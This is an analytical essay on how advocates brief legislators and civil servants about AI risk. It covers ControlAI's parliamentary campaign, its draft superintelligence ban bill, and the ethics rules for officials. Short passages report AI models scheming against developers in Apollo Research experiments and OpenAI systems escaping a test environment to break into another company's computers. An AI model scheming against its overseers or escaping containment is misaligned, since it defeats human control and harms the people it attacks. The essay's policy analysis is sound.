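# Engaging civil servants, military officers and legislators on AI risk without recruiting them to a movement

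## Who the officials are, and how influencing them differs from recruiting them

Engaging officials on AI risk means explaining severe dangers from advanced artificial intelligence to people who already hold public office, so that they give those dangers weight in their decisions. These policy-level decision makers draft, decide or carry out public policy, and range from legislators' aides and mid-career civil servants to ministers and generals. The people who engage them come mostly from small non-profit organisations. They usually do this through briefings, short meetings in which an outsider explains a problem to an official or their staff and often ends with a request. Some also give private advice for months. They mostly do not ask officials to leave their jobs or join anything, whereas organisations engaged in movement building look for talented people, often students, and help them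 make a career of reducing AI risk.

The case for engaging officials starts from the belief that they have not heard the argument. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, estimates that a majority of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Segerie heads CeSIA, a Paris-based AI safety centre, according to his profile on the OECD's AI site. Because CeSIA holds such conversations, he tells readers to discount his views. His estimate may still be right, but it does not show whether a conversation changes what an official does, which is harder to find out.

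### The dangers and the offices

Misuse, the easiest danger to explain, means that a person or state uses an AI system to do large-scale harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Much of the worry about it concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. At worst, misuse or loss of control could lead to human extinction. *AI safety advocacy*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also counts AI-enabled authoritarian rule among the severe risks.

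Experts disagree about how likely any of this is, and Segerie names the AI researcher Yann LeCun and many economists among those who reject his view. An official can also accept one danger and dismiss another. In his meetings in ministers' offices, Segerie found that concern about AI-driven cyberattacks did not carry over to loss of control. A claim that an official is "convinced about AI risk" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the risk.

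What an official can do about AI risk depends on the post. A legislator votes, proposes bills and amendments, and questions ministers or agency heads in public, but seldom settles anything alone. In the United States, a bill needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. In Britain, where the governing party usually has a majority in the House of Commons, a backbencher's influence comes more from questions, committee inquiries and pressure on colleagues. Staffers, who work for a legislator or a committee, have no vote, but they often do the first reading and drafting and so decide which problems reach the legislator.

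Ministerial advisers can influence someone with executive power. They can put a subject on the minister's agenda, change a line in a speech, or quietly drop a matter, and they usually leave when the minister does. Career civil servants stay on, and they write the options from which ministers choose, run consultations, draft guidance, and enforce the laws that parliament passes. The staff of the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced AI models and advises ministers on their risks, work in the civil service.

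Diplomats negotiate the wording of declarations and treaties under instructions from their capitals, and have the most freedom on points those instructions do not cover. Military officers work within a chain of command and decide what to require of a new system, how to test it and how far a unit should rely on it. In a democracy, elected civilians decide whether the country should have such a system.

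Segerie targets the middle of this hierarchy as well as the top because a law depends on the adviser who drafts it, the minister who makes it a priority and the office that enforces it. He adds that a president's opinion is roughly the average of what his advisers think, so reaching the president requires reaching them too. This account of how governments work is plausible, and it means that someone would have to persuade many more people.

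### Informing, persuading, asking for a stance, recruiting

Informing an official means supplying facts that bear on a decision the official already has to make. When OpenAI wanted to convert from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated. According to 80,000 Hours, two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, worked to brief those offices on what was at stake. The attorneys general could use this information without having an opinion about superintelligence, because they were reviewing the restructuring and needed to know which safeguards it would remove.

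Worldview influence is more ambitious. It changes what officials believe about a problem and how much weight they give it, while their job and loyalties stay the same. AI Safety Connect, a group that organises side events at the international AI summits, has had guests from outside the field attend a talk by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 99.999 per cent. Segerie writes that some policymakers were "shaken" afterwards. He is a sympathetic witness describing how people looked after the talk, and he does not report what they thought a month later.

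Advocates may ask officials to take a public stance. For example, a cross-party group of Canadian members of parliament signed a statement from the campaign group ControlAI. A signature does not prove that an official understands the issue or will act on it later, but voters and journalists can hold the official to the statement.

Recruitment means bringing a person into a movement, so that they take on its identity, network or career path. Marius Hobbhahn is a clear example, described in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal 2026). In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He took degrees in cognitive science and computer science, then began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. He paused the doctorate, joined a research training programme called MATS, and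 founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The book and what followed it changed the course of his life, rather than informing a decision he already had to take.

Influencing officials is not always clearly separate from recruiting them. A legislator who signs a campaign's statement hasn't joined anything, but the campaign will add the name to its list and return with another request. Advisers who help an official with small questions for a year become part of that official's circle, even if neither would call it that. People can also be recruited before they enter government. Segerie founded ML4Good, which runs short training camps for people who want to work on AI safety, and some of its former students now work at the European Union's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. A minister would see these former students as ordinary civil servants, even though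 the movement considers them alumni.

One workable test of whether an official has been influenced or recruited is what they would lose by cutting ties with the organisation. Someone whose worldview has changed can stop answering its emails and keep the belief, the job and their friends, while a recruit would lose at least one of these.

### The case against recruiting

The first obstacle to recruiting a serving official is the rules of the official's job. The UK Government's *The Civil Service code* (March 2015 version) requires civil servants to serve governments of any party equally well and not to let their personal political views determine the advice they give. They must not unjustifiably favour particular interests or use what they learn at work to further the private interests of others. They need a minister's authorisation for any contact with the media. Once ministers have decided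 on a policy, civil servants may not obstruct it by declining to act, and anyone who still cannot carry out an instruction after raising the matter must resign. A similar code covers British diplomats. Special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers, must follow the Code except for its requirements of objectivity and impartiality.

The Code does not forbid civil servants to think that superintelligence is dangerous. But if a civil servant visibly belongs to a cause, colleagues will wonder whether each memo that person writes on AI is based on the evidence or on loyalty to the cause. Civil servants also may not accept hospitality that others might reasonably see as compromising their judgement. This is a practical problem because retreats and workshops are among the movement's main ways of bringing people in.

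Informing an official, by contrast, is consistent with the same Code. Civil servants must take due account of expert advice and must not ignore inconvenient facts when they advise or decide, so an outsider who brings sound evidence helps them do their job.

The US rules separate belief from membership more explicitly. Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), a federal employee has a "covered relationship" with any organisation, other than a political party, in which they are an active participant. Active participation includes acting as an official or spokesperson, directing the organisation's activities, or spending significant time promoting its programmes. Paying dues alone does not count. If such an organisation is a party to a matter the employee is handling, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the employee's impartiality,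 the employee should step aside unless an ethics official clears or authorises them to take part.

In one of the rule's examples, a tax official chairs the yearly fundraising drive of a society for restoring a Victorian-era railway station. The official should expect doubts about their impartiality if they help decide the society's tax status. A note at the end of the rule says it does not justify excluding employees from a matter because of their "political, religious, or moral views".

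The rule applies to matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation, and not to general legislation. An official active in an AI safety group could still help draft a policy on testing AI models, but would have to consider stepping aside if that group applied to the official's office for a grant. A broader principle in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires employees to act impartially and to give no private organisation preferential treatment. These standards cover military officers as well as civilian employees of the executive branch.

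They do not cover members of Congress or their staffers, and the British Code does not cover members of parliament. Legislatures have their own ethics rules, but partisanship is part of a legislator's work. The argument from impartiality is therefore strong for civil servants, diplomats and officers but weak for politicians. Politicians are also the ones who can usefully be asked for a public stance. "People with power generally cannot sign statements," Segerie writes in *The Invisible Side of AI Governance* (2026), an essay about insider work (private advice to officials on questions they already have to answer).

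Trying to recruit officials can also make advocates less credible. Until recently, most academics regarded people worried about existential risk from AI as a fringe. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compared this attitude to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She was describing universities, not ministries, and added that safety research has since become very popular in academia.

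Officials have their own reasons to be wary. Much of the money for work on AI risk has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the movement meets hostility in Washington. In the same article, Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind, observes that outsiders have difficulty trusting the field's stated motives when they lead to the same results as deliberate power-seeking. An official who looks like a recruit faces the same distrust. 80,000 Hours also warns that a single badly run meeting can lose other groups access or credibility, because legislators and their staff have so little time.

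The career change itself is also difficult. Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience, in fields such as technology, policy, law and operations, told interviewers that entering AI safety was their most complicated career move. One senior professional went through eight stages of selection over eight months for a post managing a small team. Seven of those trying to make the change eventually felt unable to keep investing in it. The interviewers had found most of these people through an earlier article on the same hiring problems, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated people.

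Former officials may face an extra obstacle. One person who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, had heard from several people in AI safety that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for the field.

Even when an official moves smoothly into advocacy, the move can lose more influence than it gains. An official's influence comes largely from the post, and if the official leaves for a think tank, their successor may never have heard the argument. Returning to government is also hard. 80,000 Hours notes that people move from government into advocacy more easily than from advocacy into government.

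### The case for recruiting

There is some evidence, however, that recruitment works, at least on the people it has mostly sought. Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder with roots in effective altruism. Her team funds programmes that bring people into work on catastrophic risks, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

In 2020 and 2023 the team surveyed people who were already doing such work or seemed likely to, including staff of AI companies and policy organisations and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to name, without a list to choose from, the four influences that had mattered most to their career path. In 2023, 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Of 329 respondents, 82 named a university group, 66 named 80,000 Hours, 38 named the effective altruism movement's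 conferences, and 37 named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk.

These figures are good evidence that programmes influence some people's careers, but they don't show how often a programme succeeds. The survey went to people who had entered the field or were close to entering it, so it misses anyone who attended a university group and then went into another career. Respondents were also judging their own past for a funder that wanted to know whether its grants had worked. And the most common answer was a university group, which is no guide to what would influence a 45-year-old colonel.

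Segerie reports that about 186 of the 340 former ML4Good students covered by an assessment now work in AI safety, and that by the participants' own estimates about half of this work would not be happening without the camp. Elsewhere he gives a lower count, about 150 of roughly 400. Either would be a striking result for a one-week course, but people apply to these camps because they already want to enter the field, and few serving officials do.

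Bergal's main argument is that, instead of spending a stretch of time on useful work, a person can spend it persuading an equally able friend to do such work for the rest of a career, which nearly doubles the person's lifetime contribution. This is persuasive when the friend is a student. An official is already in a position to act, so the gain from a changed career has to exceed whatever the official could have done by staying. Recruitment does have the advantage of lasting longer than a briefing. An adviser who was receptive in spring may be out of office by autumn, while a recruit takes the concern along to the next job.

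Segerie also argues that a recommendation is brittle if officials adopt it without understanding the reasons for it, because when it becomes inconvenient, nobody in the office can explain why it is there or defend it. The closest he comes to an example is the European Union's Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, which he says is barely enforced because political will is lacking.

The argument is good, but it supports worldview influence, not recruitment. A civil servant can understand why a rule requires companies to report accidents, and defend it in a budget meeting, without joining anyone's network. The argument does count against the habit of giving officials a list of demands and leaving out the reasons for fear of sounding strange.

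### Telling whether anything changed

Segerie describes a policymaker's progress as a series of levels. At level 0, the official is aware that serious people think there is a big problem. At level 1, the official is convinced that AI poses an existential risk. At level 2, the official actively pushes for safety, and at level 3, the official is a champion who keeps pushing at some personal sacrifice or without allies. He roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had not reached even level 0.

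A commenter, Mass_Driver, found the steps uneven and proposed eight, which Segerie accepted. The longer version separates agreeing in private from saying so in public, and acting once from pushing regularly. The top step, where a politician persuades or directs other politicians, is close to recruitment.

Both scales suit legislators best. A career civil servant may be as convinced as anyone and still be unable to speak publicly, so a scale that treats public concern as its midpoint will rank a silent but effective official too low. Neither scale has a place for someone who has heard the whole argument and rejected it. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who favours light regulation, thinks many officials in international forums have heard about human-level AI and choose to dismiss it. If he is right, another briefing would do little to change their minds.

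A ladder that sorts outcomes instead of people avoids some of these difficulties, and fits a general as well as a backbencher.

| Outcome | What would count as evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting held | A diary entry, or a list of those present | Officials attend many meetings out of courtesy |
| Belief changed | A different answer to the same question, some time later | People tend to agree with whoever is in the room |
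| Public stance | A signature, a speech, a question in parliament | It costs some politicians little, and most career officials cannot take one |
| Official act | A vote, a clause, a budget line, an order, a test requirement | The act may have been coming anyway |
| Effect in the world | A company or ministry behaves differently, and more safely | Enforcement may be weak, and a disaster that never happens leaves no trace |

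Officials do not always move through the stages of engagement in order. An adviser whose beliefs have not changed may still put a sentence into a government document because the same wording appears in an older one and carries no political risk. A legislator may sign a statement and never mention the subject again.

The difference between the last two outcomes, an official act and greater safety, is easy to underrate. California's SB-53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents. Passing it was an official act, but whether it makes anyone safer depends on what the companies do and whether the state checks that they comply.

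Every step above the first also has an attribution problem, because it is hard to tell whether the engagement caused a decision or the official would have made it anyway. The two attorneys general, for example, imposed legal controls and safeguards on OpenAI's restructuring after advocates had briefed their offices, organised a coalition letter and filed a brief in court. But the attorneys general were also running their own investigations, with their own lawyers, into one of the best-known companies in the world, so it is unclear what the advocates added to the settlement.

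In such cases, as 80,000 Hours observes, several groups may each claim part of the credit, and they need not be lying. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Segerie quotes, thinks part of an official's confidence comes from hearing similar things from several independent groups. If so, there may be no separate share of the credit to measure for any one group.

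## Briefing members of parliament in Britain and Canada

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024. Andrea Miotti (2026), its founder and chief executive, argues that countries will not accept the drawbacks of an international ban until their politicians understand the danger. His staff therefore set out to brief as many legislators as they could on the risk of human extinction, and to ask each of them to act. By January 2026, a team of fewer than 15 people had briefed over 200 parliamentarians, mostly in Britain, and more than 110 British parliamentarians had backed the campaign. These are ControlAI's own figures, but parliamentary records show much of what the supporters did next.

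### Getting a meeting

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, gave many of these briefings and explains how she got them in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. At first she approached parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI. That helped, but it was slow and few of them had, so she began writing to parliamentarians she had no connection to. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. When someone did not reply, she assumed her email had got lost in a crowded inbox and wrote again. Nobody got angry, and some people thanked her for it. At the end of a meeting she tried to ask which colleague might also be interested. She got some meetings just by greeting people by name in the lobby.

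By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and just under a third sat in the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd or the Northern Ireland Assembly. She also held eight meetings with staffers alone. By early 2026 she had given more than 140 briefings.

Of these people, only the MPs sit in the chamber that can bring down a government. The Lords can amend and delay a bill but can rarely stop one that the government wants. The devolved legislatures have no power over national security, so nearly a third of the first group could not have voted on the laws ControlAI wanted, though they could still speak and sign.

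### What happened in the room

Two ControlAI staff usually gave each briefing, which lasted about 45 minutes. García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because a stranger from a campaign group then has to prove it alone. Instead, she handed over a one-sentence statement from 2023, whose signatories called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. She then let the parliamentarian read the names, which include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some parliamentarians remarked that even Bill Gates had signed. She would admit that the list had surprised her too, and ask what could be worrying the people who build the technology.

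She began her answer by explaining how developers build AI. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model learns from large amounts of data, and its makers cannot simply look inside to see what it has learned. She summed this up as "AI is grown, not built". She then gave evidence of misbehaviour, such as experiments by Apollo Research in which models schemed against their developers. Parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that nobody had programmed such behaviour. Next, she pointed out that the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft must show that their products are safe before the public uses them, and asked why AI should be different.

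She also brought press cuttings, which people often asked to keep, and a poll that ControlAI had run with YouGov. In the poll, 87 per cent of the British public supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. The pitch was deliberately simple because parliamentarians who support a campaign have to explain why to constituents and journalists. They cannot say, as García Martínez puts it, "It was a compelling pitch from nice people."

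Most of the objections she heard were typical of people new to the subject. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, because that is a board's job. Others suspected chief executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investors. She replied that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars. Some despaired of controlling AI when the state could not even keep videos of suicides off the internet. A sceptical computer scientist would object instead that current methods may not lead to superintelligence, or that engineers will learn to control it as they go. It is therefore hard to know how well a belief formed in these meetings would survive a briefing from someone who disagreed.

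Such second briefings do happen. Several MPs and staffers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that they found a meeting about the risks refreshing. Lord McNally recalled in a Lords debate in June 2026 that briefings to his committee had seemed to come from two directions, one of them the technology sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026, a site that republishes the official record).

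### What she learned about legislators

García Martínez judged that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Typically they had used ChatGPT for something like help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, though one staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". These are one person's impressions, and she did not test anyone's knowledge. But people who accept a briefing on AI are probably more curious about it than those who do not, so parliamentarians as a whole may well have known less.

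She attributes this to a lack of staff. An MP typically has three to five aides, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none. In an office that small, nobody can spend a week reading about AI. A clear 45-minute explanation may be the only one the legislator gets, which makes outsiders influential regardless of who they are.

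Labour and Conservative meetings felt more alike than she had expected. Party mattered less than whether an MP had a background in computing, had worked on problems that need international cooperation, such as climate change, or had a child who worked in technology. Sometimes it also mattered less than seniority. One likely reason is that the British parties had not yet taken opposing positions on superintelligence, so an MP could agree with ControlAI without siding with a rival. That could change as soon as one party leader starts campaigning on the issue.

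Halfway through one of García Martínez's explanations, a parliamentarian stopped her and said, in effect, that they could go home fully aware of the problem and still have no idea what to do about it. A backbencher who is asked about a bus route knows whom to call, but no single legislator can stop a company in California from training a model. After that, she mentioned possible next steps much earlier in the conversation, the first of which was to sign something.

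### The word "extinction"

ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a short statement. Its signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies want the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. They contrast specialised AI with superintelligence and call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

When ControlAI first showed the text to some staffers and MPs, all of them predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes feared they were right. ControlAI kept the word, and about one in three of the first 70 or so parliamentarians signed. In December 2025 the number of supporters passed 100. According to California Insider, they included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary.

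The staffers know Parliament well, and they were wrong. That is useful evidence for advocates who tone down their message on similar advice. It is weaker evidence that the strong wording lost no signatures, since ControlAI did not offer a milder statement to a comparable group. The wording also gives cautious politicians some protection, because they can truthfully say that eminent people have warned of extinction without saying that they expect it.

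The demand for binding regulation was even easier for Labour members to support. Their party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. Labour MPs who signed were asking ministers to keep a promise that they had also been elected on.

Miotti later put the success rate at about one in two. ControlAI's staff may have become more persuasive, or AI may have been in the news more. Legislators briefed early had also had more time to decide, and supporters were by then introducing the campaign to colleagues likely to agree. The rate leaves out everyone who declined a meeting or never answered. The British Parliament and the devolved legislatures have roughly 1,700 members in total, so 110 supporters amount to six or seven per cent.

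On the ladder of outcomes, a signature is a public stance. García Martínez judges a meeting by what parliamentarians do afterwards, such as signing, making an introduction or sponsoring an event. She does not trust their praise, because they are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time. Their actions do not show that the meeting changed their beliefs either, since a signatory may already have agreed.

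### Into the House of Lords

The subject came up in the Lords four times in four weeks at the start of 2026. On 8 January Lord Fairfax opened a debate by urging the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and push for an international agreement to ban it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 26 January a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, faced questions on superintelligent AI and declined to speculate about future legislation. A Conservative peer, Baroness Harding, then asked for an ethical commission like the one on human embryology that the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the 1980s (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

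Three days later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, held a debate on an international moratorium. He began by thanking ControlAI for its support, according to the official record reproduced on Parallel Parliament (2026). On 3 February Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence might arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

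Miotti says that his group's coalition led to two debates in the Lords, presumably those of 8 and 29 January. Neither was on a bill, so these too were public stances. Unlike a signature, however, a debate requires someone in a government department to write the minister's answer, and therefore to find out the government's position on superintelligence. That position did not change in either debate. The government said that the AI Security Institute was studying the risks, and it left any legislation for later.

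By March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, had gone further and proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill that would create a "kill switch", a power to shut down dangerous AI systems. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents it as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence, if passed. Such an amendment is a more serious attempt to change the law than a backbencher's own bill, because the government intends to pass its bill and has to deal with whatever members attach to it. In July Sobel was still encouraging the Lords to pursue the idea.

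### The Artificial Superintelligence Bill

ControlAI also wrote a complete bill, the *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to draft it. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in the United Kingdom. It would also create powers to monitor and restrict the precursors to such systems, and start Britain toward leading negotiations for an international agreement. The draft is titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, but Parliament's lists use the shorter "Artificial Superintelligence Bill".

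Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher up to ten minutes in the House of Commons to argue for a new law. One opponent may reply for the same length of time, and the House then decides whether to let the member bring in the bill. It usually agrees, because agreeing doesn't commit it to supporting the bill later. At that point the bill may consist only of a title and a one-sentence summary.

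The great advantage of these speeches is that members make them near the start of the main business on a Tuesday or Wednesday, when colleagues and reporters are about. Sobel's slot followed ministerial statements on Israel and Palestine and on online safety (UK Parliament, 2026). A speech at that time can bring a proposal to public attention and oblige the government to say whether it agrees.

A private member's bill very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The Commons sets aside only a few Fridays for these bills, and Parallel Parliament explains that bills whose sponsors won a place in an annual ballot have priority on those days. A bill that needs public money, as one creating a monitoring regime would, also needs a financial resolution that only a minister can propose. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published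 by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often propose private members' bills to raise awareness. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel conceded that his bill might not by itself produce an international agreement, but he hoped it would force the government to reckon with the danger.

The government said the same day that it would not back the ban but was "exploring" narrower measures on risks to national security, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The signatories included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, according to Stan (2026) in *More than 70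 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. ControlAI published the letter.

Fifteen of the signatories were former ministers, and another, Robin Butler, had run the civil service. Their experience makes the letter harder to dismiss as the work of cranks. The fact that they had left office also supports Segerie's remark that people with power generally cannot sign. Serving ministers have to support government policy in public, and Butler could not have signed while he ran the civil service. This is one reason other advocates prefer to work with ministries directly.

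Lord Goldsmith, one of the signatories, submitted a written question on the day of the letter, asking what the government was discussing with other countries about regulating superintelligence. In its reply of 28 September, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government restated its policy that existing regulators would remain responsible for most AI at the point of use, and that the AI Security Institute would go on sharing information with its counterparts abroad. It did not mention a ban or a treaty, although Burnham said on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

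The bill's next stage was its second reading, at which MPs debate whether they want a bill at all. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it twelfth of 28 private members' bills for Friday 13 November. On such Fridays the House debates bills in order until half past two, and the first one or two often fill the day. A clerk then reads out the remaining titles, and if any MP calls "Object", that bill goes no further that day. Parallel Parliament (2025) records that on 4 July 2025 MPs objected to one bill after another, including one on ticket sales, and the House put each off to another Friday.

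Sobel's bill very probably got no debate on 13 November. Five of the eleven bills ahead of it were again waiting for a second reading on Friday 4 December, when UK Parliament did not list his. It is unclear from the schedules whether somebody objected or Sobel postponed it. The government opposed the bill, and a single whip could have stopped it by objecting.

By early December 2026, the British campaign had not produced an official act, if that means a decision that binds somebody. One member had introduced a bill, which is a formal step, but neither the House nor the government had adopted any part of it. The campaign had produced public stances of growing weight, from a name on a list to a speech and then a complete draft law.

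### One campaigner in Canada

A cross-party group of Canadian MPs also signed a ControlAI statement. The campaign had one staff member in Canada and one in Germany. Miotti reports that the two had briefed about 50 legislators by January 2026 and more than 100 by March, while colleagues were also visiting congressional offices in Washington.

Miotti also says that this work led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. He and a colleague testified, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher David Krueger, and Connor Leahy, who is also known for warning about superintelligence. All of them share ControlAI's concern, but Miotti was naming allies, so his list does not show whether the members also heard from people who disagreed.

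One person could plausibly have started this. Canadian parliamentary committees choose their own subjects, and each has only about a dozen members, whose parties suggest witnesses. A campaigner who convinces two or three of them may get a hearing without winning over the rest of Parliament. A hearing ranks a little above anything in Britain on the ladder because the committee has to decide as a group to spend time on the subject, though it doesn't bind any company or minister.

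The claim of credit is much less certain than the mechanism, because it comes from Miotti himself. Canadian legislators already had reason to return to the subject, because their previous attempt at an AI law had died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Hinton and Bengio, the two most famous scientists to warn about AI, also both work in Canada. ControlAI may have turned legislators' general interest in AI towards superintelligence and suggested who should speak about it. The best evidence for a larger role would be that the member who proposed the hearings had shown no interest in the subject before meeting ControlAI's campaigner.

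### How much credit ControlAI deserves

It is unusually easy to tell who did what on Sobel's bill. ControlAI drafted it, and a backbencher with a handful of aides would have struggled to produce anything similar. When Sobel argued in July 2026 that a ban was urgent, he opened with an incident in which OpenAI's systems escaped a test environment and broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. He had proposed the kill switch months earlier, so the incident cannot be what first interested him, though it may have helped the bill get attention.

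Lord Hunt's thanks are good evidence that ControlAI helped with his debate. Its role with Lord Fairfax is more doubtful. He told the Lords that he had been interested in the dangers of AI all his life, since reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*, and had first spoken on the subject there in his twenties. He was already worried about AI, but ControlAI may have given him arguments, allies and a reason to act that month.

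Parliament had also taken an interest in AI well before September 2024. Lord Holmes of Richmond had introduced a general bill to regulate it in November 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023). In February 2025, only five months after ControlAI began its briefings, the technology secretary Peter Kyle said publicly that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. García Martínez quotes him to parliamentarians, so the campaign was using concern already present in government as well as trying to create it.

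Other groups were campaigning too. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, helped to prepare a Commons debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025. A speaker in that debate brought up a recent cyberattack that AI had carried out almost unaided (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports bills for a ban in Britain and the United States and links them to a growing fear that AI will escape human control. García Martínez herself acknowledges that outside events contributed to the change in Westminster.

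Briefings are only part of ControlAI's own work. People used its website tools to send more than 160,000 messages to British and American legislators, and its staff worked with journalists and with video makers who together have over 20 million subscribers. An MP who agreed to a meeting after 40 letters from constituents had already felt outsider work, meaning public pressure, before the briefing, so nobody can tell from the totals whether the pressure or the briefing produced the signature.

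Self-selection is the largest difficulty. The legislators who accept an invitation to discuss the dangers of AI are those most likely to find them worrying, and the most worried among them will sign. If half of them sign, the briefing could be very persuasive, or the legislators may have needed little persuading. Either would be useful to a campaign, but it will eventually run out of sympathisers to find, while persuasion could in principle reach the ministers who have so far refused.

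ControlAI could have found out without much effort. It says it began with cold outreach to every legislator, which a small team cannot do in a single week. If it had chosen the order at random, it could have compared what the early and late groups said in Parliament six months later, counting everyone it invited and not just those who came. Without such a comparison, the most reasonable reading is that ControlAI brought scattered concern together and supplied the words and the legal drafting. That probably made the debates happen sooner, and without it the bill probably would not have happened at all. There is much less reason to think it changed the government's mind.

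### Whether a signature recruits the signatory

ControlAI asks legislators to go public because it wants to create common knowledge, which means that people know something and also know that others know it. An MP who privately fears superintelligence may keep quiet so as not to look eccentric, but can raise the subject safely if a hundred colleagues have signed. Private agreement would not help, because colleagues would not hear of it. A signature, unlike a friendly conversation, also gives ControlAI something it can verify.

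Some signs point to something closer to membership. Sobel writes that he has "joined a coalition", and Miotti calls the supporters "our coalition". By 2026 ControlAI's requests had grown from regulating the most powerful AI to banning superintelligence. Its staff also want to be on good terms with the people they brief. García Martínez once worried about the time while an MP queued to buy her colleague a coffee. The colleague told her afterwards that rushing through the talking points makes someone look like a salesman, and that she should order a coffee too.

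Ordinary lobbyists do all of this, and MPs lend their names to many causes at once. Typical signatories would lose little by cutting ties, so by that test they have not been recruited. They also seem free to support some demands and not others. Sobel counted over 125 supporters in July 2026, but the September letter from MPs and peers to the prime minister had a little over 70 signatories. The absence of devolved legislators from the letter explains some of the difference, but other supporters may well have been willing to ask for regulation but not for a ban.

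Sobel is a harder case because he would lose the people who draft his bills. His own office could not replace them, so he would also lose much of his ability to pursue the subject. He depends on ControlAI's labour more than on its beliefs or companionship, and he could end that dependence by finding another lawyer.

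## Briefing the United States Congress

Advocates began briefing congressional offices more than a year before ControlAI approached British parliamentarians. They mostly met staffers, because a member of Congress employs many more staff than an MP does and relies on them for much of the reading. Advocates had been holding these meetings for three years by September 2026, when one AI researcher's public warning drew a response from dozens of members within days. The effects of briefings can therefore be compared with the effects of events.

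### The 2023 meetings

One of the first people to try briefing Congress on AI risk was a researcher who writes under the name Orpheus. He worked at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the one-sentence extinction statement that García Martínez later showed to parliamentarians. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes the 50 to 70 meetings he held with staffers in May and June 2023. He had little experience of policy work. Before leaving for Washington, he consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions could control AI. Most had never spoken to a congressional staffer about anything, and one prominent person told him not to go.

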